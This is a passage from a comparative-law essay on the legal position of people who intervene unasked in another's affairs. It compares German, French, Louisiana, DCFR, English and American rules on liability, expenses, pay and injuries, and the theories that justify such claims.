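The German rule is easier to predict, but the result depends heavily on where the emergency ends and where gross negligence begins. Suppose that at midnight, after the burst was mended, she set a fan heater on the wet carpet too close to the curtain, and it scorched the wall. If drying the hall no longer counts as averting imminent danger, she owes the whole bill for a moment's carelessness; if it still counts, she owes nothing. A French judge can reduce what she owes by less for the midnight mistake than for the one at nine, but she cannot know in advance how large the reduction will be.

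Besides the emergency, another reason to go easy on the intervener is that she is working for nothing. Justia's *Art. 3002. Gratuitous mandate; liability of a mandatary* (2009) shows that Louisiana courts can also reduce the liability of someone who accepted an unpaid mandate, even without an emergency. The Louisiana rule on interveners does not require an emergency either, so it would help a neighbour who sells an absent owner's ripe cherries a little too cheaply, whereas section 680 would not.

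The DCFR lets a court reduce or exclude her liability where that is fair and reasonable, taking into account her reasons for acting. Unlike the older codes, it also makes her pay for damage only if it came from a risk that she created, increased or intentionally perpetuated. She created the risk to the boiler, but not the risk to the hall ceiling if it was already filling with water. If she failed to notice the water, she does not pay when the ceiling collapses during the night, even if a careful person would have noticed. If she did notice and decided to leave it until morning, she may well have to pay.

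The codes also protect interveners who are too young to make contracts. If the neighbour's 15-year-old son had gone in instead, section 682 would make him responsible only under the rules on torts and unjust enrichment. He could still have to pay for something he carelessly broke, if tort law would hold a boy of his age liable, but nobody could sue him just for failing to send a message or keep receipts.

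### Should professional rescuers get the same leniency?

The usual argument for section 680 is that people who help on impulse make mistakes, and the law should not deter them from helping. That argument is weaker for a fire brigade, because it will come anyway, its members have trained for the situation, and a public authority normally pays for their errors.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered this question in 2018, after the Baden-Baden fire brigade had used foam containing PFCs, a group of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals, on a fire. The city faced a claim for the cost of cleaning up the soil. Slides from LfU, the Bavarian environment agency, summarise what four experts told the lower courts. Two thought foam had been unnecessary. A third, for the city, thought the decision to use it was within the brigade's discretion and pointed out that training materials had covered the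 long-term damage only later. The fourth thought the brigade was justified in using foam but should have chosen a different one, because the dangers of this foam had been widely published and the officer in charge should have known about them.

The standard of care could easily decide the case on those facts, because choosing the wrong foam at a burning building may be negligent without being grossly negligent. The Federal Court of Justice held that the city could not rely on section 680, so ordinary negligence was enough for liability.

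Four months later a lower court, the regional court in Koblenz, took a different view. In LG Koblenz (2018), a woman complained that volunteer firefighters had not let her move her car before they started work and had then covered it badly. The court applied section 680 by analogy to the local authority that ran the brigade and dismissed her claim.

The woman was suing the authority, not the volunteers, so leniency would have saved the authority money at her expense and probably wouldn't have encouraged anyone to join the fire brigade. The Koblenz result is still understandable, since volunteers give up their evenings and decide just as quickly as anyone else.

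The Federal Court of Justice (BGH) kept to its approach in *Pflichtwidrig unterlassene Erste-Hilfe-Maßnahmen von Sportlehrern* (2019), a case about teachers. In January 2013 an 18-year-old at a school in Hesse stopped running about five minutes into a warm-up, complained of a headache and slid down the wall. His teacher's emergency call was received at 15:27, and the ambulance arrived at 15:32. According to the hospital's report, he had by then been unconscious for several minutes and nobody had tried to resuscitate him. He suffered severe brain damage and claimed at least €500,000 for pain and suffering, as well as compensation for other losses.

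The lower courts dismissed the claim because nobody could establish when the student had stopped breathing. The Federal Court of Justice sent the case back because the lower courts should have asked a medical expert whether the ambulance crew's records could answer that. It also ruled that section 680 did not limit liability to gross negligence, because sports teachers had an official duty to give first aid and had to have up-to-date training in it.

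A doctor who makes a gross error usually has to prove that it did not cause the patient's injury. The court had extended this rule to lifeguards at swimming pools, but it refused to extend it to teachers, whose main job is to teach and who give first aid only as a secondary duty. A teacher has to meet a higher standard than a passer-by, but the injured pupil still has to prove that prompt first aid would have helped.

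This position seems sensible. The important question is whether the rescuer's job had prepared her for the emergency, and a school that trains its staff in first aid cannot claim that a collapse in the gym took it completely by surprise. The case of an off-duty nurse who stops at a road accident is harder, because she has the training but no equipment, no colleagues and no duty arising from her job. Treating her like any other passer-by would better fit the purpose of section 680, which is to encourage people like her to stop and help.

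### Interveners who should have stayed out

Now suppose an antiques dealer from across the road gets to the house first. He turns off the water, sees a damp rug in the hall and takes it away. He cleans it and sells it as his own for €1,200, although most dealers would have valued it at €800.

In Germany, the owner can hold the seller to an intervener's duties under section 687, as with the neighbour who rented out the driveway, and claim the full €1,200 from the sale. An ordinary claim for damages might give the owner only the €800 the rug was worth, and he would have to find out for himself where it went and how much it sold for.

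This is the practical value of the asymmetry Jansen defends, in which only the intervener's claims depend on whether she was right to step in. French Business Law's *Article 1301-2 of the French Civil Code*, for example, requires the owner to pay only if his business was "usefully managed". Jansen even suggests that gross negligence might be enough to impose the intervener's duties, which would then apply to a dealer who had convinced himself, on no evidence, that the rug was one he had lent the owner.

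The duties that the kind neighbour shares with the dealer are not very heavy for an honest person, who would keep the receipts anyway, so sharing them is less unfair than it may look. The law treats the two differently when something goes wrong. Section 687 lists the provisions that the owner can use against someone like the dealer, and section 680 is not among them. If the dealer cracks the boiler while turning off the water, he should therefore not be able to plead the emergency as the neighbour can.

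### The English neighbour

English law has no equivalent of sections 677 and 681 and no general duty to rescue, so the neighbour may watch the water come under the door and do nothing. If she does go in, she has to take reasonable care not to make things worse, and a court can hold her liable in negligence for the boiler. A court would be much less likely to hold her liable for failing to improve matters, such as by not noticing the ceiling. The DCFR's rule about created and increased risks is close to this position.

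The intervener can take on further duties by what she tells the owner. If she writes, "Don't worry, I'll watch the house until you're back", and he cancels the locksmith because of it, she would have difficulty justifying going home and leaving the window open. A civil-law lawyer would base her duty to continue on the fact that she began, while an English lawyer would look for a promise or an assurance on which the owner relied.

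English law also has a different rule on contacting the owner. A ship's master who does not ask the owner when he could has no authority to act for him, but Lord Kingsdown's rule does not entitle the owner to damages for that failure alone.

The English neighbour's position changes most if, at midnight, she carries the owner's two paintings to her own house to keep them dry. She then holds someone else's goods, like the salvors who stored the wheat in Manila, and must take reasonable care of them and return them when he asks. She also cannot sell them in the spring just to free her spare room. The man who sold his acquaintance's stored furniture was held liable for doing so in 1948.

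## What can the intervener recover, and who bears the cost of a failed rescue?

By seven in the morning the neighbour has paid the plumber €150 in cash and still owes his firm €250. She has given up ten hours of her night. She also cut her hand on the broken pane and missed two shifts at work, which cost her €300. She may want the owner to reimburse the €150, free her from the €250 debt, pay her for her time, and compensate her for her injury. Civil-law systems mostly agree that she should get the first two, but they disagree about pay and injuries.

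| Claim | Germany, §§ 683–685 | France, arts. 1301-2 to 1301-5 | Louisiana, art. 2297 | DCFR, V.–3:101 to 3:104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expenses | Yes, if stepping in matched his interest and will | Yes, if useful, with interest | Yes, if necessary and useful | Yes, if reasonably incurred |
| Release from debts | Yes, on the same terms | Yes | Yes, if she took them on as a prudent administrator | Yes, if reasonably incurred |
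| Pay | Not in these sections, but courts award it to professionals | No | Not mentioned | Yes, for work in her own trade |
| Her own injury | Not in these sections, but courts award it | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, if she was averting danger at a proportionate risk |

### Expenses and debts

German law applies two tests to her €150. If her decision to step in meets the test in section 683, she can claim her expenses as if she had accepted a mandate. Section 670 then covers any spending she was entitled to consider necessary in the circumstances, according to the Federal Ministry of Justice's English text.

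An intervener can lose her claim to reimbursement through a reasonable mistake about whether to step in, but not through a reasonable mistake about what to buy. If she hires a pump for €80 because the cellar seems to be filling, and the drain then clears by itself, the owner has to reimburse her. If he was about to demolish the house, he owes her nothing. A Louisiana court might refuse reimbursement even in the first case, because article 2297 covers only necessary and useful expenses and the pump proved unnecessary.

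When the intervention does not meet the conditions, the intervener is left with a claim in unjust enrichment, which is usually worth much less. Suppose she spends €500 mending a fence that the owner meant to take down, and the mended fence adds €200 to the price of the house. She can claim €200 at most, and the owner has a good argument that even this is worth nothing to him.

Release from debts matters most when the bill is large. If a storm has torn off half the roof and she orders €9,000 of scaffolding and sheeting in her own name, with only a right to reimbursement she would have to find the €9,000 first. With a right to release, she can demand that the owner pay the roofer or otherwise free her from the debt. The roofer still has a contract only with her. The DCFR rules by von Bar and colleagues go further and let her contract as the owner's representative, so far as this can reasonably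 be expected to benefit him. But a one-sided act, such as giving notice to end the owner's lease on a storage unit, has no effect if the recipient, here the landlord, promptly rejects it.

Under section 685, an intervener has no claim if she did not intend to ask for repayment. In case of doubt, the section presumes that she did not when parents or grandparents maintain their descendants, or the reverse. The DCFR has a similar rule without the family presumption. Most neighbours probably don't think about repayment while the water is running, so a court should be slow to infer from their silence that they meant their help as a gift.

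The owner may be able to pass the cost on. If the pipe burst because a builder drilled into it, the DCFR requires the builder to reimburse the owner for what the owner has to pay the neighbour.

### Pay for the work

Under Roman law, an intervener could not claim wages, and most people would be surprised if a neighbour billed them for her time. The case is different if the neighbour is a plumber and mends the pipe herself. If she had called a rival firm, the owner would have had to pay its full charge, including labour. If he owes her only for materials, she has a financial reason to call another firm instead of doing the repair.

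Jansen describes the difficulty as a conflict between two ideas. The first is that a claim to be paid for a service ordinarily requires an agreement. He points to a 1997 European directive on distance selling, which protects consumers from having to pay for things they did not order. The second is the intuition that nobody should accept certain services for nothing, above all professional help in an emergency. In the 20th century, many European courts followed this intuition and awarded professionals some pay.

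German courts have allowed interveners to charge for professional work by borrowing a rule from guardianship law, under which guardians can charge for services that belong to their own trade. The Draft Common Frame of Reference (DCFR) makes the rule explicit. An intervener who acts in the course of her profession can claim the ordinary price for such work at that time and place, if the intervention was reasonable. A plumber who spent ten hours dealing with a neighbour's leak would get her usual fee, but an accountant who spent ten hours mopping the neighbour's hall would get nothing for her time. In France, neither would be paid for her time.

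French and German judges have since become more restrictive. Jansen attributes this to doctors claiming fees for treatment that patients did not want and heir-tracers claiming fees from people who had never hired them. An heir-tracer searches archives for the relatives of someone who has died without known heirs, then offers to tell them about the inheritance in return for a share of it. In 1999 Germany's Federal Court of Justice denied payment to a tracer when the heirs he had found would not sign his fee agreement. It reasoned that he had been preparing for a contract he hoped to make, and that anyone who spends money trying to win a contract takes the risk of not getting it.

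The tracer could not have asked the heirs before he found them, which counts in his favour. But once he has found them, he can protect himself by keeping the details back until they sign. The plumber cannot hold back the repair while water is coming down the stairs, and she cannot undo it afterwards. The tracer also works mainly for himself, so he would probably fail the DCFR's requirement of a predominant intention to benefit someone else.

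Under a French statute of 2006, an heir tracer who starts a search without a mandate can claim neither a fee nor his costs, unless the estate has already passed into public administration for lack of an heir. This is harsher than the general French rule, under which he could at least have recovered useful expenses.

### The intervener's own injuries

German courts treat harm from the typical dangers of a rescue much like an expense, even though the rescuer did not choose to incur it. They would probably let the neighbour recover the €300 she lost through her cut hand, because she had to break the pane that cut her. They probably would not compensate her for slipping on her own front step on the way home.

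In one unusual group of German cases, a driver swerves into a ditch to avoid a child who suddenly cycles across the road, injuring himself and damaging his car. In 1962 the Federal Court of Justice accepted that such a driver could claim against the child as an intervener, but only if he proved that he could not have avoided the collision even with the greatest care. Otherwise he would have been strictly liable for hitting the child, so by swerving he was protecting himself from that liability. Even a successful driver received only appropriate compensation, because his own car had helped to create the danger. Since 2002 a driver escapes strict liability only in cases of force majeure, and German lawyers dispute how far drivers can still claim.

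A driver who swerves to avoid a child is hardly managing the child's affairs, and it is hard to defend making the child compensate the driver for not running them over. Jansen objects more broadly that if every rescuer can claim for injuries, the person in danger becomes strictly liable for the risks of the rescue, despite often being less to blame for them than the rescuer. The rescuer typically chose to help and could judge the danger, whereas a man who has collapsed on a frozen lake had no such choice.

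Jansen concludes that a country that wants to protect rescuers should insure them publicly, and he reports that European legislatures increasingly do so. German statutory accident insurance covers anyone who rescues another person from considerable danger to health, and rescuers pay no contributions for this cover. If they apply, it also pays for damage to their belongings, such as the phone of the passer-by who jumped into the river.

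Public insurance seems the right way to compensate people injured while rescuing others. The rescuer is compensated even if the person she rescued is poor or has died, and a survivor isn't sued for her losses. The argument is weaker for property. If a neighbour cuts her hand while saving a painting worth €50,000, it is not obvious why other people's contributions should pay for her missed shifts when the painting's owner can. Public insurance also helps only where it exists. In a country without it, someone has to decide whether the rescuer or the person she rescued bears the loss.

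The DCFR tries to use both solutions. An intervener who protects the principal or his property against danger can claim for injury and for damage to her own property if the intervention created or significantly increased the risk to her, and if that risk, so far as she could foresee it, was in reasonable proportion to the danger facing the principal. A woman who runs into a burning house easily meets the proportionality condition if she is saving a child, but not if she is saving a laptop. A court can still reduce or exclude the claim if the principal's liability would be excessive, if both were in danger together, or if she could reasonably get redress from someone else. That last ground lets a court send an insured rescuer to her insurer first, which answers much of Jansen's objection.

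In French law, article 1301-2 entitles the intervener to compensation for her loss. Article 1301-4 divides this loss as it divides a repair bill, so if a third of what she saved was hers, she bears €100 of the €300. French courts had earlier compensated rescuers by holding that they had made an agreement of assistance with the person they helped. In 1969 the Cour de cassation applied this to a man who had run to a road accident with a fire extinguisher and was injured in an explosion. The victim had not accepted any offer, but the court presumed acceptance because the offer was entirely in the victim's interest. This agreement was fictitious, like the natural lawyers' contract, but it imposed a larger liability.

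According to Jansen, the common law makes a person in danger liable to the rescuer only if that person was responsible for the danger and so invited the rescue. An English court applied this principle in *Harrison v British Railways Board* (1981), where a man tried to jump onto a moving train and the guard was hurt trying to pull him aboard. The court ordered the man to pay damages but reduced them because the guard had not followed the correct emergency procedure. The neighbour with the cut hand would need to show that the owner had carelessly let the pipe freeze, and perhaps that the owner should have expected someone to come in.

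### Who pays when the rescue fails?

If the plumber mends the pipe properly but lightning burns the house down three days later, the owner still has to pay for the repair, even though he gained nothing from it. Ulpian explained this rule in a passage preserved in the Digest, the Emperor Justinian's sixth-century collection of jurists' writings.

Ulpian held that an intervener who acted usefully can claim even if the rescue fails. His examples are a man who props up a block of flats that then burns down, and one who nurses a sick slave who then dies. Labeo, an earlier jurist, had taken the same view. Proculus objected that this could not always be right, since the owner might have abandoned the building because he could not afford to maintain it or did not think he needed it. The intervener would then be making him pay for something he had already decided to give up.

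Celsus ridiculed Proculus's objection, replying that only a person who acts usefully has a claim, and that nobody acts usefully by taking on something unnecessary that will burden the owner. Proculus's intervener fails this test, so he is not a counterexample to it. The argument depends on the word *utiliter* ("usefully"), which is the subject of Deli's article *Egy kis kozmológia*.

Ulpian then rejects the claim of someone who believed he was acting usefully when his intervention did not in fact suit the owner. He reasons that, since the law ignores how things turn out, the intervention must at least have been useful when it began. This strongly supports Jansen's view that the test is objective, and it means that the neighbour loses in the case of the house due for demolition.

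Under Ulpian's rule, the owner bears the risk of what happens after the work starts, and the intervener bears the risk of existing facts that were hidden from her. This is reasonable in both cases. If the owner had been at home, he would have mended the pipe himself and lost the same money when lightning struck, but he would never have mended it two days before the demolition. The rule is less convincing for facts that nobody could have known. If lightning had already struck and a fire was smouldering unseen in the roof when she called the plumber, the owner would have called one too, but her claim still fails under a strictly objective test.

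Modern codes mostly keep the Roman rule that an intervener can recover her expenses even if the intervention fails. Article 422 of the Swiss code states this outright for an intervener who acted with care. In Germany it follows from section 683, under which recovery depends on the decision to take on the business. Under the DCFR, recovery depends on whether she incurred the expense reasonably, and a fire that later destroys her work does not make the expense unreasonable.

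Salvage at sea works the other way round, because Article 12 of the Salvage Convention of 1989 gives salvors a reward only if their work has had a useful result. Salvors who spend $300,000 trying to refloat a ship ordinarily get nothing if it sinks with everything on board, but they can get far more than their costs if they save it. Under Article 13, the court must consider, among other things, the value of what they saved, the danger, their skill and the measure of their success. The reward cannot exceed the value of the saved property, so the owners never end up worse off than if they had lost everything.

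A salvage company can accept being paid only for success because rewards from successful attempts can cover its losses on failed ones. If it succeeds in half of its attempts and each attempt costs $300,000, it needs an average reward of at least $600,000 per success to break even. A neighbour who deals with one burst pipe in her life has no other rescues to offset a failure. Paying her only for success would also require paying her much more than €400 when she succeeds, which few owners would welcome.

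Even at sea there are exceptions. Article 14 gives salvors special compensation if the ship or her cargo threatened to damage the environment. They recover their expenses even if they save neither the ship nor the coast. If they prevent or reduce the damage, they can receive up to 30 per cent more, or up to 100 per cent more in a strong case. A leaking tanker may be worth too little to fund a reward, even though other people badly need somebody to deal with it. Under article 16, people owe nothing to the salvors who save their lives. Someone who saves lives during the operation can claim only a fair share of the payment for saving the ship or cargo, or for protecting the environment.

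### Bowen's rule in *Falcke*

English law allows claims for interventions at sea that it refuses for interventions on land. The leading authority is *Falcke v Scottish Imperial Insurance Co* (1886), in which Lord Justice Bowen stated his rule against forcing liabilities on people.

Falcke v Scottish Imperial Insurance concerned a policy on the life of a duchess. Falcke held the first of many mortgages on the policy, which would have lapsed if nobody paid the premium. Emanuel paid it, believing he owned whatever would be left of the policy after the lenders were repaid. He then claimed a lien on the insurance money, a right to be paid out of it before the others. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim. Bowen held that such a payment creates no lien and does not, "standing alone", create a duty to repay. He distinguished salvage as a special rule of maritime law, justified by the needs of trade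 and the particular dangers of the sea.

The facts were a poor test of whether helpers deserve repayment. Emanuel was looking after what he took to be his own investment. He also sought priority over other creditors, which the civil-law provisions on expenses do not give an intervener. German law would probably have excluded him too, under section 687, as a person who believes that the business is his own. So a German court might well have reached the same result in the case that supposedly separates English law from negotiorum gestio.

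*Nicholson v Chapman* (1793) is closer to the flooded house. Timber broke loose from its moorings on the Thames and drifted to Putney, where the falling tide left it on the towpath. A man carried it to safety and refused to return it until the owner paid him. The court held that he had no right to keep it. Chief Justice Eyre worried that rogues would cut boats and timber adrift to earn a reward for finding them. But he had some sympathy for honest finders and left open whether they could sue for their trouble. No English court has since given a clear general answer.

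### Expenses of people who already hold the goods

Bowen's phrase "standing alone" allowed for claims based on more than the benefit conferred. The most useful additional fact is that the claimant already held the goods and had to look after them.

In *Great Northern Railway Co v Swaffield* (1874), Swaffield sent his horse by rail to Sandy, in Bedfordshire. It arrived late at night with nobody to meet it, so the railway put it in a livery stable at its own expense. Swaffield did not collect it the next morning. He would give instructions only if the railway accepted responsibility for keeping and delivering the horse from the moment it arrived. After four months, the railway delivered the horse to his farm and sued him for the stable's charges.

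The railway won. Its contract had ended the day after the horse arrived, but it still had a duty to take reasonable care of the animal, and Baron Pollock thought it would be a "manifest injustice" to impose that duty without a right to recover the cost. Chief Baron Kelly added that the only alternative was to leave the horse at the station or on the high road, where it would be a danger to itself and to others.

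Agency of necessity, the explanation Thomson Reuters give, cannot account for the result, because the railway had been in touch with Swaffield for months. In the UK Supreme Court, Lord Sumption found neither an emergency nor an agency in the case. In his view, the railway won because it had no choice but to keep the horse.

The same reasoning can entitle an intervener to payment for work as well as expenses. The shipowner who carried petroleum back from Le Havre to London in the 1870s recovered freight for the return voyage, although he had paid no one else to carry it. In *China Pacific SA v Food Corpn of India (The Winson)*, Lord Diplock based the Manila salvors' storage claim on the same link between duty and cost. Because the salvors would have been liable for damages if they had let the wheat rot, they could charge the owner for preserving it.

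The Supreme Court extended the principle in 2012, in a case about the *Kos*, a very large oil tanker. Petroleo Brasileiro had hired the ship for three years from June 2006. When the company missed the payment due at the end of May 2008, the owners withdrew the ship, as the contract allowed. She was then at Angra dos Reis in Brazil, with one parcel of the company's oil already on board. The market rate had risen well above the contract rate, and the owners would continue only at the market rate.

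The charterer spent a day and a half trying to change the owners' minds before it arranged to take the oil back. The ship was stuck in port for 2.64 days, though one day would have been enough if the charterer had acted at once. The owners claimed hire at the market rate for that time, plus the cost of the fuel the ship had burned.

The Court of Appeal had allowed only the fuel used to unload the oil, because it thought the delay resulted from the owners' decision to withdraw. The Supreme Court allowed the owners' whole claim. Lord Sumption gave two grounds, a clause of the contract and the law about custody of goods. After the withdrawal the owners still had to take care of the oil, and the only practical way to do so was to keep it on board until the charterer removed it. Lord Mance decided for the owners on custody alone.

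Lord Sumption accepted that losing the chance to earn money with the ship for those 2.64 days was a true cost to the owners, even though they had not paid anybody. The charterer did not argue that pay differs from expenses, so the court did not have to decide how far the principle extends to pay. Lord Sumption also thought the owners might have succeeded in unjust enrichment, possibly for a different sum, but left this for another case.

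The *Kos* shows that these exceptions have little to do with kindness. The owners had withdrawn the ship to make more money and kept the oil only because they could not throw it overboard. They recovered the market rate, while a neighbour who gave up her night to save someone else's floorboards may not recover the plumber's bill. Under article 1301 or section 677, a court would first examine whether the shipowners were managing the charterer's affairs or their own.

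### The surgeons' claim in *Cotnam v. Wisdom*

American courts have been more willing to award payment to a stranger, at least if he is a doctor. In the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Cotnam v. Wisdom* (1907), a streetcar threw A. M. Harrison to the ground and left him unconscious. A bystander sent for Dr Wisdom, who called in an experienced surgeon, Dr Abel. They operated, but Harrison died without waking up.

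The doctors claimed $2,000 from his estate, and the probate court allowed them $400. Cotnam, the estate's administrator, appealed, arguing that Harrison could not have agreed to anything after his head hit the pavement and that the court would need to invent a new rule to make the estate pay. The judges answered that the law implies a contract in such a case. They knew this was a fiction, since nobody had offered or accepted anything, but it meant that the estate owed reasonable compensation for necessary treatment.

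Harrison's death did not affect the fee. A surgeon who operates with proper skill and care earns his ordinary fee whether or not the patient survives. This is Ulpian's rule for the sick slave, applied to pay instead of expenses. It also makes economic sense, because a surgeon who could charge only for patients who lived would need to charge them much more.

The Arkansas Supreme Court nevertheless reversed the judgment, because the trial judge had let the jury consider how much Harrison could afford to pay. Doctors at the time often charged rich patients more, but Harrison was unconscious and could not agree to such a fee, so his estate owed only what the services were worth.

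The American Law Institute built this into sections 20 to 22 of its *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment* (2011), which gives American law something close to a general rule about unrequested help. All three sections require circumstances that justify stepping in without a request. They then treat different kinds of help differently:

- Section 20 covers professional services needed to protect someone's life or health. The measure is a reasonable charge, and success is not required.
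- Section 21 covers action to protect property or other economic interests. The intervener must reasonably assume that the owner would want it, and the action must be effective. The measure is a reasonable charge or the loss avoided, whichever is less.
- Section 22 covers performing someone else's duty, such as supplying necessaries to his child, or dealing urgently with a danger to public health or safety that he should have dealt with. The claim extends only as far as it frees him from a duty that somebody could have enforced.

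Under section 21, if a €400 repair saves a floor worth €3,000, the neighbour can claim €400. If it saves only €250 worth of carpet, she can claim €250, and if the ceiling falls anyway and ruins everything, she can claim nothing. The Restatement thus follows Ulpian when the helper treats the patient and salvage law when she repairs the building, but without the large reward that makes salvage worth attempting. A helper under section 21 can lose everything she spent and can never make a profit.

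Section 20 also excludes rescuers who are not professionals. A passer-by who pulled Harrison off the tracks would arguably have done more for him than the surgeons did, but would have no claim for pay. American courts generally presume that such rescuers act without expecting money, as most of them surely do.

### Does English law have a form of negotiorum gestio?

Sheehan thinks the common law does have a doctrine of negotiorum gestio, and finds parallels to the English version in civil-law systems other than the German. Jansen disagrees, arguing that the common law has no such broad institution and grants equivalent remedies only in highly specific circumstances.

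Sheehan's position has support beyond the cases about horses and wheat. In *Jenkins v Tucker* (1788), a father recovered the cost of his daughter's funeral from her husband, who was in Jamaica when she died. A person who pays a bill of exchange to save someone else's credit can recover the money by statute. English courts also allow a claim for necessaries supplied to someone who lacks mental capacity. In *Re Rhodes* (1890), relatives who had paid for a woman's care in an asylum for many years lost such a claim only because nothing showed that they had meant to be repaid. Section 685 of the German code would have led to the same result.

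These cases have more in common than coincidence would explain. In each, someone needed something done, could not or did not do it, and had to pay the reasonable cost to the person who did. By combining these cases with Lord Goff's general principle of necessity as a defence, an English lawyer can piece together most of the protection the Roman intervener had.

An English lawyer cannot derive from the exceptions a rule that decides a new case. In France or Germany, a court faced with an unfamiliar kind of help asks whether it was useful or whether it matched the principal's will, and the answer largely settles the claim for expenses. An English court first asks which exception applies. If none does, Bowen's rule bars the claim, however useful the help was. The exceptions also do not all require the claimant to have acted for another person, which is what makes someone an intervener in civil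 law. The owners of the *Kos* would have recovered just as much if they had had no wish to help their charterer.

Sheehan is therefore most convincing about the defence, which Lord Goff stated in general terms. He is fairly convincing about expenses where the helper already had custody or the principal had a duty to bury, feed or pay someone. He is least convincing about losses suffered during the intervention, which he includes in the claim, because an English rescuer who is hurt normally has to prove that somebody was at fault. Sections 20 to 22 of the American Restatement provide a common-law version with general conditions, but no English court has yet adopted one.

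The neighbour has no settled right in English law to recover the £350 she paid the plumber. She had no custody of the house, and neither she nor the owner had a duty to mend its pipes. Her lawyer would have to argue that the owner has been unjustly enriched at her expense and that necessity is a good enough reason to make him pay, the kind of argument Lord Sumption left open in 2012. If she also carried his two paintings home at midnight and paid £60 to have them dried, she could cite Lord Diplock to claim the £60. The owner could reply that the railway and the salvors had received the goods under a contract, whereas she picked the paintings up herself.

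## What justifies acting for someone who did not ask?

A court that makes an owner pay for his neighbour's unrequested help takes money from a man who agreed to nothing. Legal writers have defended this on the grounds that he would have agreed if anyone could have asked him, that the law should encourage people to help each other, and that the help serves his own choices. All three grounds support making him pay a neighbour who stops a flood in his house, but they lead to different answers about how much he should pay, whether her motives matter, and how much she has to know about him.

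### The contract they would have made

The natural lawyers' fictitious contract has a modern successor in economics. Wonnell's (1998) survey of the economics of restitution starts from the cost of making a deal. People usually arrange useful services by contract, and the law can leave them to it. But if one side is unconscious or abroad, they may be unable to make a deal in time, and a court can then impose the contract they would have made. Wonnell cites Robert Long's *A Theory of Hypothetical Contract* (1984) for this idea. He also reports Landes and Posner's argument, in *Salvors, Finders, Good Samaritans, and Other Rescuers* (1978), that salvage awards come close to what shipowners and salvors would have agreed if they had been able to bargain. Jansen describes the same reading in economic work on European private law.

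Suppose the heating fails on a freezing night in a greenhouse holding €10,000 worth of orchids while the grower is on a long flight. A neighbour can hire a generator and heaters for €600, but the frost has already got in, so this has only a 30% chance of saving the plants. The attempt saves €3,000 on average (0.3 × €10,000), five times its cost, so the grower would presumably tell her to go ahead if he could answer his phone.

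They would still have to agree on how he pays. If he repays her costs whatever happens, he owes €600. If he pays only when the plants survive, €600 is too little, because she would spend that much every time and be repaid only three times in ten. To break even, she needs a reward *R* where 0.3 × *R* = €600, so *R* is €2,000.

| Gain or loss compared with doing nothing | Plants survive (30%) | Plants die (70%) | Average |
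|---|---|---|---|
| Grower, if he repays her costs | +€9,400 | −€600 | +€2,400 |
| Grower, if he rewards success only | +€8,000 | €0 | +€2,400 |
| Neighbour, if he repays her costs | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Neighbour, if he rewards success only | +€1,400 | −€600 | €0 |

A reward for success and repayment of costs come to the same amount on average, and differ only in who carries the risk. A salvage company can spread that risk over many rescues, so it would accept a reward only if it succeeds, while the neighbour would ask for her costs either way. The imagined contract therefore gives them different terms, roughly as the law does.

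It doesn't fix the price, however. For a flat fee, the neighbour would accept anything above €600 and the grower would pay anything up to €3,000. If the neighbour is the only person awake for miles, she could hold out for nearly €3,000. Courts do not award rescuers that much. As Wonnell points out, a doctor who saves an unconscious patient gets an ordinary fee, not the value of the patient's extra years. The patient would have paid that fee with several doctors to choose from, so courts imagine a bargain made in calm conditions rather than during the emergency. Wonnell also argues for keeping the price down because, if rescuers took the whole benefit, people would gain nothing from being rescued and would go to excessive lengths to avoid needing it.

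### Good and bad judges of risk

The two payment rules differ in who bears the loss when a helper misjudges the odds. Suppose she thinks the orchids have a 30% chance, but anyone who knew orchids would see that it was 3%. The attempt now saves only €300 on average and still costs €600. If the grower must repay her whatever happens, she loses nothing and he loses €300 on average. If he pays her €2,000 only for success, she collects €60 on average and so loses €540, while he comes out slightly ahead.

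If only success is rewarded, people bear the cost of their own bad judgement, and a professional who keeps misjudging will go out of business. Reimbursement doesn't penalise bad judgement in this way, which is a good reason for the civil-law requirement that the intervention be useful when it begins. If a court refuses to make the grower pay for an attempt that was hopeless from the start, the optimist bears the €600 herself.

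Rewards for success discourage some attempts that are worth making. An experienced gardener who can tell from the leaves that a rescue has a 10% chance of success expects only €200 from a €2,000 reward, so she won't spend €600 on trying, even though the attempt would save €1,000 on average. To cover her cost, the reward would have to rise to €6,000. The reward needed is the cost divided by the chance of success. At a 6% chance it equals the full value of the plants, and below that the attempt isn't worth making. A court that sets rewards after the event should therefore pay more for rescues that were unlikely to succeed, as salvage law does when it takes danger and skill into account. That is difficult, because a successful rescue tends to look easier afterwards than it did at the time.

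A pessimist is more likely to step in if she expects reimbursement than if she is offered a reward for success. Someone who wrongly thinks the plants have a 10% chance when they have 30% won't spend €600 on hiring heaters for a chance at a €2,000 reward, but she may well do so if she expects to get her €600 back.

### Is imagined consent worth anything?

Showing that someone would have agreed to something does not show that he did agree. A shop that sends a man a coat he did not order cannot make him pay for it by proving that he would have bought it.

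Wonnell accepts that the consent is only hypothetical. The imagined bargain is evidence that the owner gains by his own standards, which is a reason to make him pay but doesn't amount to a promise. The shop may have equally good evidence about the coat, but it could have asked first. Where a deal is easy to make, Wonnell sees no advantage in letting people provide a service first and demand payment later, which is how he explains why courts reject claims from officious helpers. The argument from hypothetical contract therefore depends entirely on bargaining being difficult or impossible, and it doesn't support the neighbour if the grower can be reached by phone.

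The theory also needs an assumption about what the imagined parties know. The owner of the house due for demolition on Monday would have known about the demolition when bargaining, and would have refused to pay for a plumber. That supports Jansen's objective test. The theory gives a different result from that test in the case of the unseen fire in the roof. Neither side could have known about the fire, so both would have agreed to the repair, and the neighbour gets her €400.

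Kostritsky, who writes about the terms that courts add to contracts, criticises hypothetical-bargain reasoning more generally because many proposals of this kind never compare the costs and benefits of legal intervention. For unrequested help, this means comparing owners who are billed for something they did not want with owners who lose something because nobody dared to act. Wonnell's survey comes close to making this comparison. He would confine claims for such help to cases in which bargaining is difficult and the benefit is obvious enough that a court is unlikely to get it wrong.

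### Encouraging people to help

The DCFR aims to encourage neighbourly solidarity, which has little to do with the terms two strangers would agree on. Kortmann's *Altruism in Private Law* (2005) likewise organises the subject around the good Samaritan, and asks whether the law obliges us to help and what our legal position is if we help.

Solidarity explains some rules that are puzzling under the hypothetical contract. A heating engineer who saves the orchids purely for money provides the same service as a kind neighbour, yet the helper's intention matters under the DCFR. Solidarity also fits the rules that helpers are repaid without profit and treated leniently if they make a mistake while rushing to help. It explains salvage much less well, because nobody expects a tug owner to act out of concern for the shipowner.

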